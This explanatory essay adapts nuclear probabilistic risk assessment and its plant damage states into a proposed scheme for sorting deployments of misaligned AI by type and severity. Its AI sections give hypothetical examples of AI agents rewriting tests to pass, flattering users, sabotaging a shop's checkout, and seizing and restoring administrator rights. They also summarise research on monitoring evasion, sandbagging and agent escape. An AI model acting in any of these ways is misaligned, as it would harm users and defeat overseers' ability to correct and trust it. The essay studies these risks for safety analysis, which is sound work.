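# Sorting deployments of misaligned AI into damage categories by type and severity

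## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also known as probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), is a method for estimating how dangerous a complex system is. Analysts work out what can go wrong, how likely each course of events is and what would follow. Nuclear engineers rely on it heavily. When they study accidents that damage a reactor's core, they sort the accidents into groups, called plant damage states, and estimate the consequences of each group separately.

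The proposal is to do the same for artificial intelligence. An AI model is misaligned, roughly, when it persistently pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Analysts could sort deployments of such models into "damage categories", each with its own estimate of harm, instead of counting them all as one kind of event. Knowing why nuclear analysts needed this sorting helps in judging whether it would be useful for AI.

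### How a nuclear risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025). Its two main tools are the event tree and the fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) dates their first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

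A probabilistic risk assessment starts from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core, the example in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts estimate how often a pipe of that size breaks. They then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail, so each path is one possible accident. For each branch, a fault tree traces the failure of a whole system down to combinations of smaller failures, such as a pump and a valve failing together.

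A path's frequency is the frequency of its first event multiplied by the probability of each later step. For example, if the pipe broke once in a thousand years and the backup cooling failed one time in a hundred, that path would lead to damage once in 100,000 years. The frequency of an outcome is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that lead to it.

Nuclear risk assessments have three levels, and each level uses the results of the one before. Level 1 covers the path from the initiating event to core damage, which means severe overheating of the reactor fuel. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, analysts add the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency.

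Level 2 runs from core damage to radioactive release. Much depends on the containment building, which is the gas-tight shell around the reactor, and on physical questions such as whether tubes in the steam generator rupture and whether the core debris settles in a form that water can cool. Analysts use the answers to work out how much radioactive material escapes, what type it is and how soon it escapes.

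Level 3 covers the health and economic harm that follows from the release. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, analysts must account for the weather, where people live, the emergency response and how the surrounding land is used. They then estimate early deaths and injuries, later cancers, and the cost of evacuation, relocation, lost property and decontamination.

The same three levels are standard internationally. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), analysts have carried out Level 1 studies for most of the world's nuclear power plants. The later levels are harder. Level 1 uncertainties are relatively small because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems very well, whereas a Level 3 result can depend on wind direction.

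### Why analysts count damaged cores

Only a Level 3 assessment estimates the risk to the public, which is the subject of the safety goals the NRC set in 1986. Under those goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. Operating the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer.

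*Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, sets out the arithmetic. Americans run a risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for a plant's neighbours is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million. The average risk of fatal cancer is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit for cancer deaths is 2 in a million.

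Checking a plant against numbers like these is slow and uncertain. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, judges direct measurement of such deaths nearly infeasible in practice. The NRC therefore adopted easier targets, based on events that would come before the deaths. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000 years. "Early" means that people nearby might not have time to evacuate. Core damage frequency stands in for cancer deaths, and large early release frequency for early deaths.

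Core damage is a surrogate end state, meaning an intermediate event that analysts estimate in place of the final harm because it is easier to estimate. The rationale is that a plant that rarely damages its core will rarely have much radioactive material to release.

The surrogate has held up well as a safety limit. EPRI considered a hypothetical plant whose core is damaged exactly as often as the target permits, and assumed that every accident was as bad as a severe case from a later NRC study. The risk of cancer death was still about 70 times below its limit, and the risk of early death was more than 20,000 times below its limit.

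The frequency of large early releases looks much weaker as a measure of harm. An older demonstration that the early-release target was strict enough relied on an assumption, based on the Surry plant in Virginia, that a large early release would give a person nearby about a 3 percent chance of early death. In the later study, the chance was 1.5 in a million for one of the plants covered. The plants and the modelling differ, but these two estimates for an event with the same name are a factor of 20,000 apart. EPRI concludes that the frequency of large early releases may not mean very much as a measure of risk.

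### What the count leaves out

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that stuck open. About half the core melted, but the containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, according to an older account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above normal background radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

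In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three cores melted, and this time the accident breached all three containment vessels. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) records that more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes and that many still could not return four years later. A tally of damaged cores counts one for Three Mile Island and three for Fukushima, but those numbers don't show how differently the accidents turned out.

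*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023), a draft study of one American plant, shows how much the outcomes of core damage can vary within a single reactor. About 1 percent of the core damage frequency comes from accidents that lead to a large early release. Some 60 to 90 percent comes from accidents in which containment fails later, depending on whether they start with a fire, an earthquake, high winds or a fault inside the plant. Large late releases cause no prompt deaths in the study, though they can cause cancers and heavy economic losses.

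Another comparison in the same study is more relevant to AI. Sancaktar and colleagues modelled the plant as it stood in 2012, and again with better pump seals and portable backup equipment. In the model, these upgrades cut the frequency of core damage by 38 percent, from about once in 6,700 years of operation to about once in 10,800. The risk of fatal cancer within ten miles fell by 37 percent, so core damage frequency was a good surrogate for cancer risk.

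The risk of early death fell by only about 12 percent. Most of that risk comes from accidents in which reactor coolant escapes through connecting pipes, and the new equipment does little to prevent them. These accidents are a form of containment bypass, meaning that radioactive material has a path around the containment building. Because the frequency of core damage accidents fell by a larger percentage than the risk of early death, the average core damage accident is now about 40 percent more dangerous in terms of early deaths. The absolute risks are very small in both versions of the plant, but the example shows that a single count tracks harm only while the mix of accidents stays the same.

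White also points out that the NRC's staff derived the surrogate targets from a large reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. Core damage in a 5-megawatt microreactor would be a much smaller event because the reactor would hold far less radioactive material.

Plant damage states address part of this problem. They connect Level 1 to Level 2, and each groups accidents that are similar enough at core damage for analysts to treat them as a single case from that point on.

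### The AI parallel

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for risk estimates too. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on what it is. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe directly looks at least as hard as a Level 3 assessment. A surrogate is appealing for the same reasons as before, and "a developer deployed a misaligned model" is a natural candidate. That event comes before the harm, and tests of the model might give some idea of how likely the event is.

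The word "persistently" in the definition of misalignment rules out isolated slips, such as a wrong date in a summary. Deployment covers any release or use of a model, including use inside the company that built it. Deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, is a separate subject, and Jackson and colleagues devote most of their attention to it. This surrogate would therefore cover only some of the routes to an AI catastrophe, whereas the main route to a reactor disaster goes through core damage.

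Four types of misalignment are candidates for the categories. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests, as when a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan to someone about to put their savings into it.

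A sabotage-prone model is inclined to damage or degrade work or systems it can reach. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that maintains a shop's website might plant faults in the checkout page. A power-seeking model is inclined to gain access, resources or influence beyond its task, or to resist correction. An office assistant that needs only a calendar to book meetings might give itself administrator rights over the company's email, then restore them after someone takes them away.

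A count of misaligned deployments gives a chatbot that flatters its users the same weight as an assistant that seeks power. If half of all misaligned deployments were sycophantic and developers fixed every one, the count would fall by half, but the chance of a catastrophe might hardly change. It might also fall more than expected, since a mild fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could add up to a great deal of harm. We can't tell which from the count alone. The proposal is to sort misaligned deployments into damage categories and estimate, for each one, how often it occurs and what tends to follow from it.

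A literature search found no published scheme that sorts deployments of misaligned AI into damage categories. The closest existing work is the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do and which parts of society it could affect. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. The framework groups hazards by their source and the parts of society they affect, rather than sorting deployments by the kind of misalignment involved. The damage categories in the sections below are therefore an illustration built to test the idea, not established practice.

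The analogy is weakest at the earlier step of identifying how a system might fail. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify most of these ways in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits AI systems poorly, because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Nuclear analysts built their damage states on a Level 1 analysis that they trusted. AI has no equivalent yet, and damage categories would not provide one. An analyst who uses them has to assume that a misaligned model is already in use, and can then estimate how much harm that kind of model is likely to do.

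## How do reactor analysts sort accidents into damage states?

A Level 1 assessment ends with a list of accidents that damage the core. The list usually has dozens of important accident sequences, perhaps a hundred, according to *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to the NRC's 1990 study of five American plants. Each sequence can come about in many ways, and one at the Surry plant covers 216 combinations of equipment failures and human errors.

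Analysts sort the accidents into plant damage states and follow each state through to a release of radioactive material. Following every combination separately would take far too long, and most of the work would be repetition.

### The rules for grouping

The IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025) contains the international rules for sorting accidents into damage states. Accidents in the same damage state should unfold at a similar pace, leave the containment building and its safety systems in a similar condition, and put similar stress on the building. Accidents that meet these criteria should also release similar amounts of radioactive material.

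The cause of an accident matters for this sorting only if it affects what happens after the core is damaged. For example, an emergency generator might be unavailable because it failed to start or because a crew had taken it apart for maintenance. Analysts need to know which to estimate how likely the accident is, but the difference rarely matters once the core is damaged, because the reactor has no power either way.

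Every accident should end up in exactly one damage state. To check this, analysts add up the frequencies of all the damage states and compare the total with the core damage frequency from Level 1. They have to justify any difference. This check wouldn't reveal a severe accident wrongly put into a mild state, because the total would still be correct.

The IAEA also recommends tracking every simplification, since each one adds uncertainty, and warns against assumptions that would understate the release.

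A more practical difficulty is that the Level 1 model often lacks information needed for the sorting. For example, many reactors have sprays that cool the air inside the containment building and wash radioactive particles out of it. A Level 1 model can leave the sprays out because they may not affect whether the core is damaged, but they can greatly affect how much radioactive material escapes. Analysts then have to extend the Level 1 model. One way is to attach a "bridge tree", an extra event tree covering the missing systems, to the end of each accident sequence.

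A set of damage states may also become inadequate when conditions change. During refuelling, for instance, the lid of the reactor vessel may be off and the hatches of the containment building open. Damage states designed for a reactor at full power don't cover those situations, so analysts have to add new ones.

### Intact or bypassed containment

Reactor analysts first sort accidents into two groups. In one, radioactive material escapes from the reactor's cooling system into the containment building. In the other, the building offers little protection because it has already failed or the accident bypasses it.

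This division determines how much analysis remains. If the building is intact, analysts need a full event tree to work out how the accident could develop and whether the building would hold. If radioactive material already has a way out, they can often go straight to estimating the release. Some bypass accidents still need a small event tree, because operators might close the leak or water covering it might trap some of the material.

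Analysts also need to record different attributes in the two cases. For an intact building, they need to know, for example, the pressure in the reactor and whether the sprays work. For a bypass, they mainly need to know what the material passes through on its way out and how soon it escapes.

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* describes two main bypass routes at Surry. The first involves pairs of one-way valves that separate the high-pressure reactor coolant from the low-pressure pipes of an emergency cooling system. If both valves in a pair fail, coolant rushes into the weaker pipes, which the analysts assume burst outside the containment building. Core damage follows about an hour later.

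The second route is through a steam generator, where hot reactor coolant flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. If a tube breaks, operators have about 45 minutes to lower the pressure. If they don't, coolant will probably escape through safety valves on the steam line, and the valves will probably stick open. In this case, core damage doesn't begin for about 10 hours.

Both accidents count as containment bypass, but the second leaves about nine more hours to respond before the core is damaged. The IAEA therefore recommends recording the type and size of a bypass as well as whether one occurred.

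### One damage state at Surry

The NRC appendix follows a single accident from start to finish. The accident begins when the Surry plant loses its outside power supply. Surry has two reactors and three emergency diesel generators, one for each reactor and a third that can serve either. The first reactor's own generator and the shared one both fail to start, which leaves that reactor in a station blackout, meaning it has no alternating current (AC) power.

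A steam-driven pump can still send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. But a safety valve on the steam side sticks open, and the water drains away quickly. The pump empties its 100,000-gallon tank in about an hour. The operators have to open a valve by hand to use the 300,000-gallon backup tank, and they fail to do so.

Without cooling, the water in the reactor boils off until it no longer covers the top of the fuel. At this point the Level 1 analysis ends and the Level 2 analysis begins.

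This sequence belongs to a damage state labeled TRRR-RSR and accounts for about three quarters of the state's frequency. The state includes two other sequences. In one, the steam-driven pump fails at the start. In the other, which is much less likely, a relief valve on the reactor's own cooling system sticks open. A fourth sequence also fit, but the analysts dropped it because it was so rare.

The analysts expect this damage state an average of 4.8 times per million reactor-years, or about once every 200,000 years for one reactor. Each letter of the label describes the plant at the moment the water level falls below the top of the fuel. "Recoverable" means a system is not running but could run if AC power returned.

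| Position | Letter | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | The reactor's cooling system is intact |
| 2 | R | Emergency core cooling is recoverable |
| 3 | R | Heat removal from the containment building is recoverable |
| 4 | R | AC power can return from outside the plant |
| 5 | R | Water in the refuelling storage tank has not gone into the containment building, but could if power returned |
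| 6 | S | The steam-driven feedwater pump failed at or soon after the start; the electric pumps are recoverable |
| 7 | R | Cooling for the seals on the reactor coolant pumps is recoverable |

Most of the label means that nearly everything would work again if the power came back, which matters a great deal for what happens next. The label leaves out why the generators failed and whether anyone forgot to open a valve, because neither would change the later course of the accident much.

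The grouping loses some detail. In the rarest of the three sequences, coolant escapes through an open relief valve, yet the first letter still marks the cooling system as intact. The missing detail probably matters little here because that sequence contributes so little to the total.

### Reducing the number of states

Sorting accidents by many attributes can produce more damage states than analysts can handle. The IAEA allows analysts to merge similar states and choose one accident to represent them all, after checking that it gives a suitable upper bound. They can also drop states that fall below a chosen minimum frequency. In both cases, they have to consider how the change affects the results.

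Dropping states is the riskier remedy, since a rare state can still account for much of the harm. The guide therefore calls for particular care with any state that could lead to a large or early release. Analysts may want to run a detailed calculation even for a very rare state if the release could be severe.

At Surry, the NRC analysts used a cut-off of one occurrence in 10 million reactor-years. That left 25 damage states for accidents that begin inside the plant, a category that by convention includes loss of outside power. The analysts then placed the 25 states in seven groups according to how the accident starts. From most to least frequent, the groups are:

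1. slow station blackouts
2. losses of coolant through breaks or leaks
3. fast station blackouts
4. bypass through burst low-pressure pipes
5. transients, which are disturbances that require the reactor to shut down
6. transients in which the reactor fails to shut down
7. ruptures of steam generator tubes

The third group contains only one state, TRRR-RSR. The main report further condenses the list to five groups by combining the two kinds of blackout and the two kinds of bypass.

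The burst-pipe bypass shows how easily a cut-off could exclude an important accident. The NRC puts its mean frequency at 1.6 per million reactor-years, well above the cut-off of 0.1 per million. Its median frequency is only about 0.05 per million, below the cut-off. The mean is so much higher because the estimates are extremely uncertain and a few high ones pull it up. If the analysts had applied their cut-off to the median, they would have thrown out one of the plant's two main bypass routes.

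### From a damage state to an outcome

The NRC analysts next worked out what could happen after core damage. The Level 2 event tree for Surry has 71 questions, such as whether power returns, how the reactor vessel fails and whether hydrogen burns. Many of the answers are uncertain, so the analysts ran the whole assessment 200 times with different plausible values. The appendix follows the fourth run, in which TRRR-RSR is ten times rarer than average, at 0.48 per million reactor-years.

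Early on, analysts estimate the chance that power returns before the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel. In this run the chance is 61 percent, and if power does return in time, the vessel will probably survive. The most likely outcome of the damage state, at 55 percent, is that both the vessel and the containment building hold.

The appendix follows the less likely branch to show a worse accident. Molten material bursts out of the vessel, and the pressure in the containment building rises to about 83 pounds per square inch. The containment can withstand 163 pounds per square inch in this run, so it holds.

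Power then returns and the sprays start. They condense the steam that had kept the building's hydrogen from burning, and the hydrogen ignites. The pressure reaches about 100 pounds per square inch, but the building holds again. The molten core melts through the concrete foundation a day or more after the accident began.

The tree has too many paths to follow separately, so the analysts sort the outcomes as well, using 11 characteristics. In this run, the damage state TRRR-RSR leads to 22 outcome groups. An accident in that state has a 1.7 percent chance of ending in the group that contains the foundation melt-through.

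To find out how often this happens, analysts multiply the frequency of the state by the conditional probability:

0.48 per million reactor-years × 0.017 ≈ 8 per billion reactor-years

Slow blackouts can end in the same way. The probability that one does is much lower, at 0.0026, but slow blackouts are about 19 times as frequent as fast ones in this run, so they contribute about 24 per billion reactor-years, three times as much as fast ones. Together, the two contribute about 32 per billion. A damage state that rarely leads to a bad outcome can still be the main source of that outcome if the state is common enough.

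The analysts then simplified the outcomes further by treating a melt-through of the foundation as a late leak in the building. Less radioactive material escapes through a melted foundation than through a late leak, but the analysts found it very hard to estimate how much less, and they expected melt-through to add little to the overall risk. Treating it as a leak probably overstated the release slightly.

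### The conditional probability table

Repeating this for every damage state produces a table of conditional probabilities. According to the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, each entry is the probability that an accident beginning in a given damage state will end in a given outcome group. The table below shows part of the result for Surry. It covers the five condensed groups and one outcome, late failure, in which the containment building leaks late in the accident or the core melts through the foundation.

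| Group of damage states | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | Chance of late failure |
|---|---|---|
| Station blackout | 28 | 7.9% |
| Loss of coolant inside containment | 6.1 | 5.5% |
| Containment bypass | 3.4 | Not applicable |
| Transients | 1.8 | 1.3% |
| Transients with failure to shut down | 1.4 | 4.6% |
| All of the above | 41 | 5.9% |

The frequencies of the five groups add up to the total, as the IAEA's check requires. A separate calculation put the core damage frequency at 40 per million instead of 41. The NRC attributes such small differences to the different numbers of uncertain quantities in the two calculations.

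On average, the containment building keeps the radioactive material inside in 81 percent of these accidents. It fails late in about 6 percent and early in 1 percent. The remaining 12 percent or so are bypass accidents.

Dividing the bypass group's mean frequency by the total, 3.4 by 41, gives a lower figure of about 8 percent. Part of the gap may come from averaging over 200 runs, since the average of many ratios generally differs from the ratio of two averages. A few accidents from other groups can also become bypasses later, for example if hot gases rupture a steam generator tube.

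The cause of an accident can change these odds considerably. When a fire or an earthquake damages the core, the chance of late failure rises to almost 30 percent.

Bypass accidents are a small share of core damage, but they release far more radioactive material than most other accidents. In the median estimate, about 10 percent of the reactor's most volatile material, including iodine and caesium, escapes. The NRC notes that models typically start to predict early deaths at around that level. After a late failure, the release of most elements is several orders of magnitude smaller, although iodine can still escape in larger amounts. The sprays do little to reduce the release in the worst bypass accidents, which the agency calls "risk-dominant".

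Bypass was also the main source of early-death risk at the plant that Sancaktar and colleagues studied for the NRC's Level 3 PRA project. The project relies mainly on methods already in routine use, but the NRC had to go beyond them in a few areas, including accidents that affect several reactors at one site and accidents involving spent fuel.

None of these figures can be applied directly to another reactor. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, another part of the 1990 study, reports significant differences among the five plants in how often core damage occurs and which events contribute most to it. It attributes these differences to how the plants are designed and operated.

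### Who decides what a state records

At Surry, the Level 2 analysts chose the seven characteristics in the label because they would have to use it. They worked backwards from the questions in their event tree. They used the first letter to answer the tree's first question, about the condition of the reactor's cooling system, the fourth to answer a later question about AC power, and the seventh to answer one about cooling for the pump seals.

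The analysts then examined every combination of failures and assigned it to a state. According to the NRC, this often meant going back to the Level 1 event trees and fault trees for information that nobody had needed when calculating the core damage frequency.

Each later step follows the same principle. Analysts group the outcomes of Level 2 by how much radioactive material they would release and when. They then group the releases by how many early deaths and cancers they could cause and how much warning people would have. This leaves between 30 and 60 groups for the final calculation.

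*A new interfacing approach between level 1 and level 2 PSA* (Duflot, Rahni and colleagues, 2014) describes the method used at IRSN, a French nuclear safety institute. IRSN runs its Level 1 and Level 2 models on different software, and the list of damage states is the only link between them. The Level 2 model can't recover any fact about an accident that the states leave out, so the states may need to record a lot of detail.

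For one type of French reactor, the team defined 36 "interface variables". Some describe the accident, for example by giving the size and location of a pipe break. Others record whether the sprays and the instruments that measure the core's temperature still work, and whether staff can use the main control room.

The team builds the values of each variable from yes-or-no questions. The variable for high-pressure injection, a system that pumps emergency water into the reactor, uses three:

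- Have the operators started the system?
- Can it inject water directly?
- Can it keep working after it switches to recirculating water that has already passed through the reactor?

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but the variable has only five values. If the system can't inject water at all, the other two answers make no difference, so those four combinations become one value, and the other four stay separate. A working system that nobody has started is different from a broken one because someone might still start it.

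Sometimes the Level 1 result lacks information needed to assign an accident to a damage state. For example, a large pipe break and failed containment sprays may be enough to identify an accident in Level 1, but not to determine whether high-pressure injection works. Analysts then split the accident into two cases, one in which injection works and one in which it fails, and calculate a frequency for each.

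Even if each of the 36 variables had only two values, there would be almost 69 billion possible combinations. The team's software picks out the combinations that occur in the Level 1 results, except those below a frequency cut-off, so the team doesn't have to list every possibility.

Duflot and colleagues also merge damage states differently depending on the purpose. They support each assessment with 100 to 200 detailed simulations of how an accident unfolds, and several damage states can share one simulation. For example, the simulation doesn't need to specify whether the containment building is properly sealed, but the damage states still have to record it because the team needs it to calculate the release.

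Damage categories for AI would need the same backward planning. People estimating the harm from a misaligned deployment would first have to decide what they need to know, such as how many people use the model or what systems it can reach. A test that detects misalignment may not record either fact, just as a Level 1 model may leave out the sprays.

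## What would an AI damage category have to record?

Before deciding which facts to record, analysts need a way to tell a good set of categories from a bad one. The nuclear rules for damage states translate into four tests:

- Each deployment fits only one category.
- Every deployment fits some category.
- Deployments in the same category lead to similar harm.
- Analysts can assign the category from what they know when the deployment begins.

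The totals are wrong when categories overlap or leave gaps, because some deployments are counted twice and others not at all. Categories that mix mild and severe cases have the same weakness as a plain count of misaligned deployments, because the average harm per deployment changes with the mix.

Assigning the category in time is harder for AI than for reactors. Nuclear analysts sort hypothetical accidents in a model they built, so they can look up whether a pump works, or extend the model until they can. An AI analyst sorts real deployments and has to get the facts by testing the AI model or asking whoever uses it. Cases within a finer category would be more alike, but sorting them would require more facts, some of which nobody may have on the first day.

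### How existing classifications perform

Analysts could sort reactor accidents by their causes, by the state of the plant at core damage or by the releases that follow. Damage states sort them by the state of the plant, but most classifications of AI incidents sort by cause or by the harm that results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes both kinds. The MIT AI Risk Repository's scheme sorts by cause, including whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional and when it happened. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, sorts by harm, such as injury, financial loss or violations of human rights.

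Definitions of an incident also differ on whether they include harm that could have happened but didn't. A damage category has to specify whether it counts such harm, because it has to cover deployments that haven't hurt anyone yet.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) uses 904 scenarios to test for 37 AI behaviours, which it sorts into six groups to make the results easier to interpret. Behaviours in the same group need not do similar harm.

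Research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, offers closer candidates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, score models on three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They distinguish five motives:

- curiosity, or exploring beyond the assigned task
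- self-preservation
- power-seeking
- pro-AI bias, or favouring the interests of AI over those of people
- sycophancy

The team used 29 evaluation tasks to measure 13 aspects, including three capabilities and five forms of evasion. It multiplies the three factor scores to get an overall loss-of-control score because it expects serious risk only when all three factors are present.

This framework describes the state of a model, and its score has some predictive value. Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, and another AI model checked the record of what each one had done. A model's overall score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often it completed a harmful objective unnoticed. The correlation was weaker (0.57) across individual pairs of model and scenario. At least one scenario included an instruction to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so a failure there partly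 measures obedience.

As a set of damage categories, the framework meets only the timing requirement, since developers can run the tasks before release. Every model gets a score for every motive, so none belongs to a single category. Reward hacking isn't among the motives. The framework treats sabotage as a form of evasion and focuses on interference with control mechanisms, so an agent that plants faults in a shop's checkout page has no obvious place in it.

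Models with similar total scores can also pose different dangers, as Huang and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5. Suppose one model scores 0.6 for motive, 0.5 for capability and 0.2 for evasion, and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplied together, each model's scores give a total of 0.06. The first model would probably misbehave more often than the second, but be more likely to get caught when it did.

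The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) instead sorts outcomes into three grades. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain, such as an OpenAI agent making a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

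To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, based on a threshold the US government has used for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict.

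The grades are supposed to combine severity with persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. The scenarios rarely gave enough detail about persistence, so the team used the same economic estimate for both, and in practice the grades measure the size of the damage.

The middle grade covers an extremely wide range of harm, even though grading by outcome should group similar harms together. It runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, the top of the scale, a factor of almost 400,000. Stix and colleagues also describe their boundaries as inexact and note that an event can cascade from one grade to the next.

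The clearest problem with the grades is that nobody could have assigned one to the shopping agent before it acted. An agent with the same flaw and access to a company's bank account might have done far more damage. The grades would work better as consequence classes, the levels of final harm that an analyst estimates for each damage category.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. It gives each risk a value on seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it involves one AI agent or several, and whether it spills over to people outside the activity that caused it. The dimensions mainly describe what causes harm and how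 it happens.

Describing a case by a list of values is the same idea as the seven-letter label at the Surry plant, and it is worth keeping. These particular values would not work as damage categories, and they fail all four tests:

- Several of the risks can occur together, as Chin points out, so one deployment could belong to more than one.
- The list covers only catastrophic risks and is not exhaustive even for those. It has no place for an ordinary sycophantic chatbot.
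- The values say little about the amount of harm. Sudden loss of control, which in Chin's scenario ends in human extinction, has "internalized" reach, a value meant for harm that mostly stays with those directly involved.
- Some values depend on how events unfold. An analyst can't always tell at the start whether harm will follow a simple chain of events or build up through feedback between systems.

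Nine of the 42 entries in Chin's summary are just "variable". Chin designed the scheme to help people choose safety measures and did not assign probabilities or severities.

### Why the type of misalignment is not enough

A damage category would have to record severity as well as type, because a type such as reward hacking, sycophancy, sabotage or power-seeking describes only a tendency. Suppose one company uses a power-seeking model to answer questions about train times and another uses the same model to manage its staff's passwords. The second deployment could do much more harm, but the simplest alternative, sorting by type alone, would put both in the same category.

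*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the same point about agents in general: the model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether misbehavior leads to harmful action. A misaligned agent with tools only for reasoning could still deceive its users, but it couldn't act on anything itself.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were of tools for changing something outside the model, such as files or bank balances, rose from 27 to 65 percent. Downloads show what people installed rather than what their agents did.

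Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, puts the relationship into a formula:

chance of an escape = chance that the agent tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

An "escape" here is any action that takes effect outside the limits the operator set. If an agent oversteps in 10 percent of its attempts at a task, and its surroundings fail to block 20 percent of those oversteps, 2 percent of attempts end in an escape. Halving either of the first two percentages halves the escape rate. A category based only on type would cover only how often the agent oversteps.

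Bouke also reviewed 22 reported incidents, and in 20 of them the agent's surroundings allowed the action to take effect. That share is probably higher than it would be for all attempts, because blocked attempts are seldom reported.

### Six attributes

The illustrative scheme below adds five attributes to the type of misalignment.

| Attribute | Values | What an analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
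| Type | Reward hacking, sycophancy, sabotage-prone, power-seeking | What is the model inclined to do? |
| Concealment | Yes, no | Does the model hide its conduct? |
| Access | Chat, tools, privileged systems | What can the model change? |
| Scale of use | Small, medium, large | How far could one fault spread? |
| Withdrawal | Possible, not possible | Can anyone take the model out of use? |
| Monitoring | Works, does not work | Would harmful conduct be stopped in time? |

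Access needs a careful definition, because "tools" could mean anything from a search engine to a trading account. Here, "chat" covers models that can look things up but can't change anything. "Tools" covers models that can edit files or send messages, and "privileged systems" covers models that can move money, alter permissions or run live infrastructure.

A system's deployment context, its opportunities to affect the world and the permissions it holds can be known early. Stix and colleagues recommend acting on these factors because researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

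An analyst should also record the scale of a model's use, added up across all deployments with the same kind of access. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would reach every agent built on it. An analyst who rated each deployment separately might mark a thousand of them as "small" and overlook that they all use one model.

If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 0.1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be 63 percent. Copies of one model may not be independent. In that case, under Bouke's formulas, the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent, but if one copy escaped, many others might too.

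Whether a model can be withdrawn depends mostly on how the developer released it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), which comes to about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million.

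Concealment is a separate attribute because a model can know about a monitor without evading it. On Huang and colleagues' scale of 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation. They averaged only 0.18 for sandbagging (hiding their abilities) and 0.21 for sabotage, with large differences between models. If analysts assumed that every model aware of its monitor would deceive it, they would put far too many models in the worst categories.

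Monitoring counts as working only if it stops harmful conduct before the damage is done. Similarly, Bouke says a monitor changes the chance of an escape only if it can halt the agent rather than just observe it. Many deployments would be hard to place in a category. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73 percent of agents' actions overall, 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Its Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't check the underlying data by hand.

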